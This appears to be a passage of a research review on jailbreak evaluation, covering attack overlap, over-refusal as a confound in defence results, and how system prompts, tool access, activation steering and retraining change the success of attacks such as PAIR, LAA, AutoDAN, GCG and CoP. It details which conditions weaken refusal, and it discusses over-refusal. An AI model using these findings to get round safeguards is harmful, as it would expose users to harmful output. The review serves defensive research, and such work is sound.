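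A good result on unseen attacks can mislead in the same way. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out four attack families in turn and reports that its detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. All four families are meant to make a model reveal its system prompt, so a detector could recognise that shared goal even if the attacks used quite different methods. Jailbreaks are used to get many kinds of harmful content, so a detector has no single goal to look for.

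### Protection from refusing everything

A model that refuses every request blocks every attack, so its transfer matrix would contain only 100% entries, which would look like complete overlap.

In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained several defences on plain harmful requests, handwritten jailbreaks and GCG prompts, along with an equal number of harmless prompts. They then tested the models on nine types of attack, six of them absent from training. Their own method, AttentionSwitch, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts how strongly selected attention heads influence the result. LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights instead of the model's own.

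The table shows results after training on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The last column covers harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Model and defence | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Harmful-looking requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, none | 87.5% | 99.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1, ordinary fine-tuning | 98.7% | 4.4% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1, AttentionSwitch | 99.6% | 98.0% | 13.2% |
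| OpenChat-3.5, none | 43.2% | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| OpenChat-3.5, LoRA fine-tuning | 99.95% | 1.2% | 95.2% |
| OpenChat-3.5, AttentionSwitch | 91.6% | 98.2% | 4.4% |

LoRA fine-tuning rejected more attacks than AttentionSwitch on OpenChat, but the resulting model rejected nearly everything, and its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 64% to 24%, about what guessing would achieve. AttentionSwitch barely changed how the model treated harmless requests, so over-refusal cannot explain most of its gain in protection. However, the attack figures average over known and unknown attacks, so they do not directly measure protection against new ones.

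Partial over-refusal is harder to notice. When Obidov and colleagues increased the training data for a third defence, ASGuard, from 30 to 120 prompts, the share of attacks on OpenChat that it rejected rose from 75.1% to 97.6%, but the share of ordinary requests answered fell from 93.6% to 70.8%.

Examples of an attack can help protect a model from jailbreaks even if that attack never worked on it. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) defended Llama-3-8B by adding demonstrations based on one type of attack to its prompt, then scored its resistance to test jailbreaks from 0 to 1. Without a defence, optimised suffixes succeeded 62% of the time and role-play never did. Yet the model scored 0.890 with demonstrations based on role-play, slightly higher than the 0.846 it scored with those based on suffixes. Since the model had no measured weakness to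 role-play, the demonstrations may have worked mainly by encouraging it to refuse.

In a later experiment on Ministral-3-8B, Zhou, Lu and colleagues included over-refusal in the score:

score = 0.8 × resistance to attacks + 0.2 × (1 − share of harmless test requests refused).

A model that refused everything would score 0.8, compared with an average of 0.62 for defences based on two randomly chosen attacks and 0.85 for the best pair. Because a useless model can get a high combined score, resistance and over-refusal should be reported separately.

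### What to measure on harmless requests

Several kinds of harmless request can reveal over-refusal, and each exposes a different problem. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) uses the first four kinds in this table.

| Harmless requests | What more refusals would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | The model refuses more of everything |
| Requests with alarming words, such as "kill" | It reacts to individual words |
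| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests | It reacts to the topic |
| Harmless requests in jailbreak-like framing | It reacts to the style of known attacks |
| Harmless requests rewritten by the held-out attack | It rejects that attack's format, whatever the request |

Testing a defence only on ordinary requests can miss unnecessary refusals. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports two defences that refused under 1% of ordinary questions on average. On XSTest, which contains harmless prompts designed to resemble unsafe ones, they raised the refusal rate from 12.2% to 20.5% and 28.3%. Jailbreak-like framing also causes refusals. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of harmless requests framed this way.

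The last row of the table bears most directly on overlap. Suppose a model refuses 40% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones when both are written in a particular cipher. After training on role-play, it refuses 90% of the harmful requests in that cipher. If it now refuses 10% of the harmless ones, it still distinguishes between the two. If it refuses 85% of them, it has mostly learned to reject the cipher. An unusual format alone can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet refused 69.44% of safe inputs in one test of models that accept images, and suggests that the inputs' unfamiliar form was the cause.

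Researchers should also check that the model's answers to harmless requests are useful. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs its jailbreak tests with two sets of harmless requests, but counts only refusals. A model could pass such a test even if it answered every harmless request written in cipher with nonsense.

Even a fair set of harmless requests doesn't show how much protection a general increase in refusal would have provided. To estimate this, researchers could give the original model a stricter system prompt, adjusted until it refused as many harmless requests as the trained model. Any extra protection the trained model had against the held-out family would then have to come from something else, perhaps a repaired weakness or a better general ability to recognise harm. Training another model only on plain harmful requests would help to separate those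 two explanations. If that model resisted the held-out family just as well, the known attacks used in training would have contributed nothing specific, and the protection would not be evidence that those attacks share a weakness with the held-out family.

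## How overlap changes with the state a model is in

Researchers usually test jailbreaks on a model with no assigned role, earlier conversation or tools. Companies then deploy the same model as a tutor, a coding assistant or an agent that sends emails. Two attacks that succeed on the same requests in testing may not succeed on the same requests in deployment.

### What counts as a model's state

A model's state is the set of conditions under which its fixed weights answer a request.

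| Kind of condition | Examples | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Context | System prompt, assigned role, earlier conversation, available tools | The text the model reads besides the jailbreak prompt |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, limits on which tokens the model may pick | How each token is chosen from the model's probabilities |
| Runtime settings | Quantisation, the code that computes attention, activation steering | The calculation that produces those probabilities |

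Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, so strictly speaking it slightly changes the weights. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs. Apart from steering, the division of states follows *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

The same text can be part of the model's state or part of an attack, depending on who supplies it. An instruction to act as a novelist is part of the state when a developer puts it in the system prompt, but it is a role-play attack when an attacker writes it into the prompt.

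*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reproduces 30 attacks under common conditions, treats ASR as a function of the dataset, model, judge and protocol. State would presumably come under protocol, where it is easy to overlook. Park and colleagues instead write ASR as a function of the model m, the attack a and the state s. For individual requests q, this becomes

ASR(m, a, s) = average of p(m, a, s, q) over all requests,

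where p is the attack's chance of success on that request in that state. Outcome overlap depends on how p varies across requests for two attacks, so it can change with s too.

### Three attacks and five personalities

Park and colleagues tested PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN on seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They built jailbreak prompts for 50 requests with each model in its default state, then sent the same prompts to that model under five system prompts, each describing a personality strong in one of the "Big Five" traits. The models ran at temperature 0, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Without an attack, no request succeeded in any state.

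The results for two of the models show how much the effect varied:

| Model and attack | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 4% | 2% | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN | 16% | 16% | 16% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Llama-2-7B, LAA | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR | 4% | 8% | 8% | 6% | 2% | 12% |
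| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 54% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAA | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |

On Llama-2-7B, PAIR and LAA looked equally weak in the default state. With the conscientious personality, LAA's attack success rate rose by 56 points, AutoDAN's stayed the same and PAIR's fell by 2. (The paper's text gives a 4-point rise for PAIR, but its table shows the 2-point fall.) A tester who saw only the default state would have had no reason to expect this difference between PAIR and LAA.

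Some of the personality prompts are probably relevant to safety, although Park and colleagues describe them as irrelevant. The agreeable prompt describes the model as a moral compass, which might explain why AutoDAN's attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities gave a higher ASR than the default, which is about what chance would produce. If all six states were equally vulnerable and their results differed only at random, at least one personality would beat the default about five times in six, ignoring ties, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations.

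The size of the changes is better evidence. With 50 requests, each one changes the ASR by 2 points, and an ASR near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±14 points. Comparing two states on the same requests is more precise, but a difference still has to reach 12 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Of the 105 differences between a personality and the default, 16 were at least that large, and 15 of those were on Llama models. The rise from 2% to 58% is far too large to be due to chance.

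That rise also depends on the requests. It appeared again when Park and colleagues used 520 requests from AdvBench, the source of the original 50 (1.5% to 53.9%). On two other collections, LAA never succeeded on Llama-2-7B in any state, as judged by a search for refusal phrases. The fall on Llama-3.1-8B with the extraverted personality appeared on both of these collections, with LAA's success rate dropping from 97% to 69% on one and from 90% to 60% on the other.

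### Ordinary roles and small changes of wording

Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts that users had shared online, because few companies give their models a personality test profile. On Llama-2-7B, all 15 raised LAA's ASR above the default 2%, to between 10% for an executive assistant and 86% for a creative writing coach. On Llama-2-13B, where the default was 14%, ASR ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor. A data analyst role gave 74% on the 7B model and 12% on the 13B model.

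Every role and every personality raised LAA's attack success rate on Llama-2-7B, so the presence of such a system prompt may matter more than its content. The study did not test this with a neutral prompt of similar length.

The wording of a personality prompt also affects the ASR. Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each personality and tested them with LAA on Llama-2-13B. The traits kept the same order on average, from openness (46.8%) down to agreeableness (18.4%), and differences between traits accounted for about 74% of the variation. But the original agreeable prompt had lowered the ASR from 14% to 6%, while most of its paraphrases raised it, with results ranging from 8% to 32%. Testing only one prompt per role can therefore give the wrong direction for the effect.

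The gaps between states also depend on the decoding temperature. On Llama-2-7B, the gaps under LAA were widest at temperature 0 and narrowed as the temperature rose, while under AutoDAN they were narrow at temperature 0 and widened.

### A link to refusal

Park and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama-2-13B's activations at the last token before the answer to distinguish LAA's successes from its failures. The probe achieved an AUROC of about 0.97. They call the axis defined by its weights refusal-related, by analogy with the refusal direction. States whose activations lay further along this axis on average had higher ASRs, with a correlation of 0.94.

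The correlation adds little evidence beyond the probe's accuracy, because a probe that scores successful attacks highly will give a high average score to any state with many of them. A better test used the 15 role prompts, which were not used in training, and gave an AUROC of 0.89 and a correlation of 0.61. This suggests that different kinds of system prompt affect something in common, though Park and colleagues do not claim that movement along the axis causes the attacks to succeed. They tested only LAA, so it is unclear whether a role that moves LAA's prompts along the axis moves PAIR's the same way.

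### What the success rates imply about overlap

The ASRs in each state only set limits on overlap. On Llama-3.1-8B in its default state, LAA broke 45 of 50 requests and AutoDAN broke 27. They must have broken at least 22 of the same requests, so their Jaccard index was between 0.44 and 0.60. When only the system prompt was changed, to give the model an agreeable personality, LAA broke 26 requests and AutoDAN broke one, so the index fell to at most 0.04.

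Most of that collapse reflects AutoDAN's failure in the agreeable state. Phi may not have changed between the two states, since it could have been anywhere from −0.31 to 0.36 in the default state and from −0.15 to 0.14 in the agreeable one.

Park and colleagues must have recorded a verdict for every request to calculate these rates, so they could work out the actual overlaps. The closest result they published sorts 520 requests by whether LAA succeeded on Llama-2-7B in the default state, only with some personality, or never. It never succeeded on 12% of the requests about malicious software and 67% of those about terrorism, though only 12 requests were about terrorism. This result compares states under a single attack, so it doesn't measure overlap between attacks. The paper mentions a public repository for its role prompts and paraphrases, but doesn't mention one for the results of individual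 requests.

They do propose a summary measure, the State Sensitivity Indicator:

SSI = 1 − 2 × standard deviation of ASR across states.

A value of 1 means the ASR was the same in every state. Like the Variant Sensitivity Measure for attack configurations, this metric doesn't measure overlap. AutoDAN also scores 1 on Llama-3-8B, where it failed in every state.

### Jailbreak prompts built for another state

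If a prompt built in the default state does worse in a new state, the model may resist the attack better there, or the search may have tailored the prompt too closely to the default state. AutoDAN's fall to 2% could have either cause. A rise in success is easier to interpret because the prompt was not built for the new state, so the model must be less resistant to that prompt there.

Park and colleagues checked this for LAA by rebuilding its prompts with each personality in place. The rebuilt prompts had ASRs within 12 points of those of the reused prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B the ASRs were the same, so a poor fit to the new state probably does not explain why LAA did worse there.

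However, about 80% of the rebuilt suffixes were identical to the originals, so the search had barely adapted to the new state. PAIR might adapt much more, because it revises each prompt in response to the model's answers, but Park and colleagues did not rebuild prompts for PAIR or AutoDAN.

Both designs are useful, because reused prompts represent an attacker who copies a published jailbreak without knowing the system prompt, while rebuilt prompts represent an attacker who can experiment on the deployed system. A study of overlap should use the same design for every attack. If one attack's prompts are rebuilt for the new state and another's are reused, the two attacks may succeed on different requests for that reason alone.

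### When the model has tools

Giving a model tools can change whether it refuses a harmful request, even without an attack. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that supplies the software functions each task needs. They moved the models in steps from ordinary conversation to using tools. The table shows refusal rates for three of the models.

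| Model | Conversation | Agent-style system prompt | Tools visible, but told to reply in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 85% | 78% |

Refusal fell in all eight models from the first condition to the last, by 15.5 to 84.4 points. Making the tools visible accounted for 35–88% of the fall, even though the models had instructions to answer in prose. The system prompt in that condition also encouraged tool use. Without that encouragement, visible tools still accounted for 23–62% of the fall.

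The models still represented harm when they used tools. A harm direction calculated from ordinary conversations separated harmful from harmless tasks in the tool setting, with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.91. But at the same score on a harm scale shared by both settings, the models refused less often when using tools. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools raise the level of perceived harm at which a model refuses.

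They also ran GCG with tools and in conversation, on tasks that the model refused in both settings. Within 40 search steps, GCG broke 83% of these tasks on Llama-3.1-8B with tools and none in conversation. The gap was smaller on Qwen3-8B (92% with tools and 25% in conversation) and smallest on Ministral-3-8B (100% and 92%).

Part of the difference may come from the measurements. In the tool setting, the researchers checked whether the model called the relevant function, while in conversation they used a language model to judge whether the response was a refusal. GCG also had to target different outputs in the two settings.

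The study tested only one attack, so it cannot show whether overlap changed. It does show that a baseline measured in conversation can't be used for an agent. Llama-3.1-8B refused only about 10% of the harmful tasks when told to use tools, so almost any two attacks would appear to overlap strongly, only because the model complies without either of them.

Researchers could limit the comparison to requests that the model refuses in every state, but these are the requests it refuses most reliably, and attacks may overlap differently on them than on the rest.

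### Steering for harmless purposes

Activation steering lets developers adjust a model's behaviour without retraining it, but it may also change how well jailbreaks work, as Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities*. Using only harmless data, they calculated one steering vector to make models refuse fewer harmless requests and another to make them write in JSON, a structured data format.

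Without an attack, Llama-3-8B answered 2% of 400 harmful HarmBench requests, and the compliance vector raised that share to 38.5%. On Llama-2-7B, the JSON vector raised the share from 0% to 11.5%, although a file format has no obvious connection with safety. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's token probabilities most in the first few words of the answer, where refusals usually start.

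They then ran three attacks on Llama-2-7B, including CoP, which searches for effective combinations of persuasive tactics. They ran each attack from scratch against the steered model, which Park and colleagues did not do.

| Attack | Requests | Unsteered | JSON steering | Compliance steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 26% | 34% |
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 88.75% | 95% |

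Compliance steering raised CoP's ASR the most in percentage points (18, compared with 10 for PAIR), but it doubled PAIR's ASR and increased CoP's by less than a quarter. Which attack benefited more depends on whether the gain is absolute or relative, so researchers should publish the rates themselves. The differences for PAIR and TAP are also only two to seven requests each.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested two simple attacks on six models while steering them towards traits such as openness or sycophancy. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50. On Qwen2.5 14B, the average change was 21 points for prefix injection, 16 for refusal suppression and 3 for plain requests. The same vectors can therefore look almost harmless in a test without jailbreaks.

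On five of the six models, a vector's effect on prefix injection correlated at −0.92 or stronger with how far the vector pointed along the refusal direction. But removing that part of each vector reduced the average change in ASR on those models by only about 15–25%, so steering must also affect refusal in other ways, some of which might help one attack more than another.

### Crossing attacks, states and runs

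To find out whether overlap depends on state, researchers need to run every attack in every state on the same requests, several times each. They should also run the plain requests without an attack, so that each state has its own baseline. Nguyen and colleagues likewise call for matched baselines in tests of how sensitive an attack is to a model's settings.

For average success, this comparison isolates the interaction between attack and state:

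interaction = (A's ASR in state 2 − A's ASR in state 1) − (B's ASR in state 2 − B's ASR in state 1).

The interaction leaves out any effect that the state has equally on both attacks. With LAA as attack A, AutoDAN as attack B and the conscientious personality as state 2, the interaction on Llama-2-7B is (58 − 2) − (16 − 16), or 56 points.

But an interaction of zero does not mean that overlap stayed the same. In this invented example, each attack has an ASR of 40% in both states:

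| | State 1, requests 1–50 | State 1, requests 51–100 | State 2, requests 1–50 | State 2, requests 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Attack B | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The attacks work best on the same requests in state 1, but in state 2 one attack works best on the requests where the other works worst. After correcting for noise, their success rates across requests have a correlation of 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2.

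Researchers can detect this change by applying the same subtraction to each request separately. The result is +40 points for every request in the first half and −40 for every request in the second. These average to zero, but their spread shows that the state changed which requests each attack breaks, and differently for each attack.

With real data, some spread will come from chance. Each value combines four estimated success rates, so it is noisier than any one of them. The split-half method for success rates works here too. If the two halves of the runs give unrelated values, the spread is probably noise. Researchers should also correct the correlation between A and B separately in each state, because the attacks' results may be more repeatable in one state than in the other.

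Two further controls would address the problems in the existing studies. The first is to build a version of each attack in each state and test both versions in both states, which would show whether an attack works because the state is weak or because the prompt fits that state. If a state is weak, both versions should do well there, but if fit matters, each version should do best in the state it was built for. The second is to word each system prompt in several ways, which would show whether a result depends on the role or on one particular description of it.

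Such an experiment need not be very large. Testing three attacks and a plain-request control in two states, with three wordings each, would take 24,000 answers for 100 requests with ten runs. Larsen collected almost three times as many to study plain requests alone. Testing prompts built in both states would nearly double the number of answers, and searching for the prompts could take more computation than collecting the answers.

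## Whether overlap found on one model holds for another

Overlap can change with a model's system prompt, tools or settings even when its weights stay fixed, and developers also replace the weights when they train a new model. Most jailbreak studies test one saved copy (checkpoint) of each model, so their results may partly reflect chance in that model's training.

### Retraining on the same data

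Pretraining, which produces a base model, and the later post-training on conversations both involve randomness. Chang and colleagues measured how much this randomness affects which jailbreaks work.

Chang and colleagues used 25 data recipes, each a different way of selecting and filtering pretraining text. Earlier researchers had trained three 1-billion-parameter base models on each recipe. The three differed only in their pretraining seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training, once with each of two post-training seeds, which change only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models.

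Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Of these prompts, 1,212 came from HarmBench and 2,000 from WildJailbreak. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how often each model did not refuse. They then correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise with the split-half method.

| What two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
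| The same data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the base model nor the data recipe | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes.

Data might matter more if the recipes were less alike, since several are filtered or mixed versions of the same text. The most unusual recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated highest. Models trained on it correlated at 0.794 with one another but at 0.647 with models from other recipes. Data also seemed to matter more for how often models failed to refuse. The recipe explained about 49% of the differences in average non-refusal rates (95% confidence interval 12% to 70%).

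Reusing the seed did not reproduce the same weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed, starting weights and data order. After post-training, models from the three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, only slightly more than models with different seeds. The two new runs used the same hardware and software, but their models still correlated at only 0.851. Tiny rounding differences during training apparently grew into differences in which prompts worked.

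### Pairings of template and request

Any two models will agree to some extent on which attacks succeed, because some templates are strong and some requests are hard on every model. Chang and colleagues removed both effects from the results on the HarmBench prompts, which use 91 templates. The remaining variation depends on the pairing of template and request. For example, a story template might work unusually well for a request about burglary.

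| What two models share | Correlation before removal | Correlation after removal |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.982 (calculated) | 0.946 |
| The same data recipe only | 0.772 | 0.421 |
| Neither | 0.741 | 0.365 |

Removing the effects of overall template strength and request difficulty widened the gap between the first two rows from 0.210 to 0.525. Models with the same base still agreed closely on which templates worked for which requests, while models from separate pretraining runs agreed much less. Much of the agreement between separate runs therefore came from some templates being strong in general and some requests being hard in general.

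The ranking of templates also changed with retraining. The best template on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of model pairs with the same base model, but in only 27% of pairs with the same data recipe and different pretraining seeds, compared with about 1% expected by chance. A template can lose first place to one that is almost as good, so reversals of larger leads are more informative. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, a new post-training seed reversed their order 2.2% of the time and a new pretraining seed 25.3%. For leads above 20 points, the figures were 0.05% and 8.9%.

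Retraining rarely turned a very reliable jailbreak into one that almost never worked. A prompt that succeeded at least 90% of the time on one model also did so on a model from another run of the same recipe in 60.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% for models with the same base. But only about 0.2% of prompts succeeded at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other.

### What one checkpoint can show about overlap

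Chang and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt detailed claims about overlap based on one checkpoint. The best evidence that two attacks share something specific is overlap that remains after removing the effects of attack strength and request difficulty. In this study, the corresponding part of each model's results changed most with retraining.

Testing more requests on the same checkpoint would measure overlap on that checkpoint more precisely, but it would not show how another training run would have turned out. A new post-training seed isn't an adequate substitute for a new pretraining run, since it barely changed which prompts worked.

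However, the study compared models, not pairs of attacks, so it does not show that overlap itself changes with retraining. Two attacks could start breaking different requests but still overlap completely, as in this invented example with ten requests:

| | First training run | Second run, attacks change together | Second run, only A changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests broken by attack A | 1–5 | 6–10 | 6–10 |
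| Requests broken by attack B | 1–5 | 6–10 | 1–5 |
| Jaccard index | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both versions of the second run, attack A breaks none of the requests it broke before. Whether A still overlaps with B depends on whether B changes in the same way, which Chang and colleagues did not test.

To test whether overlap holds across models, researchers could run every attack on the same requests for several pretraining runs. Using three base models with two post-training seeds each would show whether the overlap between a given pair of attacks is roughly stable or changes sharply. With ten attacks, 100 requests and 20 answers per prompt, the six models would generate 120,000 answers, compared with 9.6 million in the original study. Chang and colleagues have released their models, so nobody would need to repeat the pretraining.

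It is also unclear whether the effect is as large in bigger models. The gap between shared and separate pretraining runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, all on one data recipe. These figures show no steady trend to extrapolate to models hundreds of times larger. Repeating the study at larger sizes would take a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

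The main results count any coherent answer that isn't a refusal, even if it contains nothing harmful. This choice seems to make little difference to the comparison between models. When the researchers counted only answers that their judge labelled harmful, the three average correlations were 0.986, 0.836 and 0.803.

The judge also made many mistakes. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which the researchers lowered to 27.8% after checking a sample of answers. Two of the researchers then labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's verdicts. On their labels, pairs with the same base still correlated more strongly than pairs with different bases. The difference was 0.156, compared with 0.203 on the judge's labels. Its confidence interval is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, but excludes zero.

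### Why jailbreaks transfer between models

A jailbreak transfers if a prompt that works on one model, the source, also works on another, the target. To study transfer, Angell, Brinkmann and He tested 33 attacks on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They reported the work in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), whose final version is titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026).

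According to the 2025 version, they applied every attack to 313 requests and collected ten answers to each prompt. A model using the StrongREJECT guide scored every answer from 0 to 1. From these scores they calculated

strength on the source = average of the ten scores

success on the target = highest of the ten scores.

They then measured how similarly two models process 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. Calling each instruction and one of its 100 neighbours a link, they defined

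similarity = links found in both models ÷ links found in either model.

This is a Jaccard index for links instead of broken requests.

Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak's strength on the source model and the similarity of the two models both predicted transfer. They used AUROC to measure how well strength on the source predicted which prompts would score above 0.5 on the target. Pairs of very similar models never had a low AUROC, whereas only some of the less similar pairs had a high one. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these models, which form 15 distinct pairs.

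Similar activations may predict transfer partly because models that have them are alike in other ways. Models from one family, for example, often also have similar training data and safety training. The researchers also chose to measure activations 80% of the way through each model because this depth predicted transfer best, so the relationship may look stronger than it would on new models.

To test whether similarity itself causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made some models more alike by distillation, in which one model, the student, is trained to imitate another, the teacher. They used three pairs from different families, such as Qwen2.5 14B as the student and Gemma 2 27B as the teacher. They trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To keep it refusing harmful requests, they also trained it on 5,120 of its own refusals. The training data included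 none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

Distillation raised similarity by at least 0.10 in all three pairs, and from 0.28 to 0.42 for Gemma and Qwen. After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher, whichever minimum strength the researchers used. GCG suffixes built against the distilled students also transferred better than those built against the original students.

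This is better evidence than the correlation, but the result with ready-made jailbreaks has another possible explanation. The teacher did not change, so its average score could only have risen because a different set of prompts now counted as strong on the student. If distillation made the student harder to jailbreak, only prompts that work on most models might still count as strong. Distilling the same student from a third model would be a useful control. If transfer to the original teacher rose just as much, similarity to that teacher would not explain the increase.

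### Do similar transfer patterns show a shared weakness?

In a qualitative analysis in the 2026 version of their paper, Angell and colleagues found that persona attacks transferred between models far more often than ciphers did. They suggest that attacks in ordinary language exploit ways of representing text that many models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models.

A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that some models cannot read a given cipher, while nearly all can play a character. Researchers could first test each cipher on harmless questions to find which models can read it, then compare transfer among only those models.

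Two attacks can succeed on the same models without exploiting the same weakness, as the invented success rates below illustrate.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Role-play | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Cipher A | 60% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Cipher B | 5% | 50% | 5% | 60% |

Persuasion and role-play have a correlation of 1 across the four models. This could be because model 1 has weak safety training and model 4 has strong safety training. The two attacks could still work in different ways, as Zhao and colleagues' results on Llama suggest for persuasion and fixed templates. The two ciphers have a correlation of −0.98 because each works only on the models that can read it, but both might exploit the same lack of safety training on encoded text.

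Researchers could learn more by comparing how success on each request changes from one model to another:

change in A = A's success rate on model 2 − A's success rate on model 1

change in B = B's success rate on model 2 − B's success rate on model 1.

If the change in one attack's success between two models correlates across requests with the change in another's, something that differs between the models affects both attacks. Models that differ only in their pretraining seed would be especially suitable for this comparison, because their data and safety training are the same. Comparing changes also removes any difficulty that a request has on both models.

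A correlation could still arise because model 2 is more vulnerable to every attack on certain requests. Subtracting the average change for a varied set of other attacks would remove much of this effect. If the results for two role-plays still changed together, and those for a cipher did not change with them, that would be fairly good evidence that the role-plays depend on the same feature of the model.

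### How transfer and variation between training runs can coexist

Angell and colleagues argue that shared representations make jailbreaks transfer, while Chang and colleagues found that retraining on identical data changes which prompts work. These findings are compatible, partly because the correlation between separate runs was still high, at 0.811. Strong jailbreaks also transferred well in Chang and colleagues' study, which took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. A model from a different run of the same recipe failed to refuse them 93% as often as the first model did, and a model trained on different data did so 92% as often.

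The two studies also emphasise different parts of the results. Transfer across a varied set of prompts can be high if models agree on which attacks are strong and which requests are easy. Chang and colleagues found the largest differences after removing the effects of attack strength and request difficulty.

Two models can also represent text in much the same way but in different orientations, just as two maps of a city show the same streets close together even if one has north at the top and the other has east. Angell and colleagues' similarity measure depends only on which instructions are neighbours, so rotating all of a model's activations would not change it.

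Chang and colleagues compared refusal directions in 12 models from one data recipe. The directions of separate pretraining runs were almost perpendicular, and removing another run's direction from a model had almost no effect. The researchers then fitted a rotation that lined up one model's activations with another's on 512 instructions. Removing the rotated direction increased compliance with plain harmful requests about 90% as much, on average, as removing the model's own direction. With a rotation fitted to mismatched instructions, the figure was 4%. How well the rotated direction matched the model's own did not predict how much compliance rose, so the two may not be the same direction.

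Even if two models have similar refusal mechanisms, the same prompt may affect those mechanisms by different amounts. To test this, Chang and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt activated one model's refusal direction near the end of its computation. They then adjusted a second model, from another pretraining run, so that each prompt activated its refusal direction to a matching degree. Across 12 tests, the adjustment closed about 49% of the gap between the correlation for models from separate runs and the correlation for models with the same base. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike.

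About half of the difference between runs therefore seems to depend on how strongly each prompt triggers refusal, at least in these small models. Calculating Angell and colleagues' similarity measure for the same models would further test this explanation. If separate runs were very similar on harmless instructions, shared representations could explain why jailbreaks transfer in general, but not which template works with which request.

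### New versions of deployed models

A developer can release a new version by training a new base model or by changing the post-training on the old one, and users may not know which. Keeping the base model does not necessarily preserve its weaknesses. The figure of 0.984 applies only when the post-training data also stay the same.

Chang and colleagues changed the safety data for three base models from one recipe. They replaced 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public collections and left the rest of the training unchanged. The table shows the corrected correlations between the resulting models and the originals, and its middle row compares original models with each other.

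| Models compared | All prompts | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Different pretraining runs, same safety data | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Different pretraining runs and safety data | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Across all prompts, changing the safety data had a larger effect than changing the pretraining run. Nearly all of that effect came from WildJailbreak, a collection that had also supplied almost 50,000 examples for the original safety data. On the HarmBench jailbreaks, models with the same base still agreed more than models from separate pretraining runs. The average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25% with the replacement data, so the models seem to have learned from it to refuse more jailbreaks overall.

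Training the same base model on different safety examples greatly changed which WildJailbreak prompts worked. This complicates the view of Angell and colleagues that transfer comes from shared representations and not from safety training. Shared representations may explain why many jailbreaks transfer, but safety data can still determine which of them a particular model resists.

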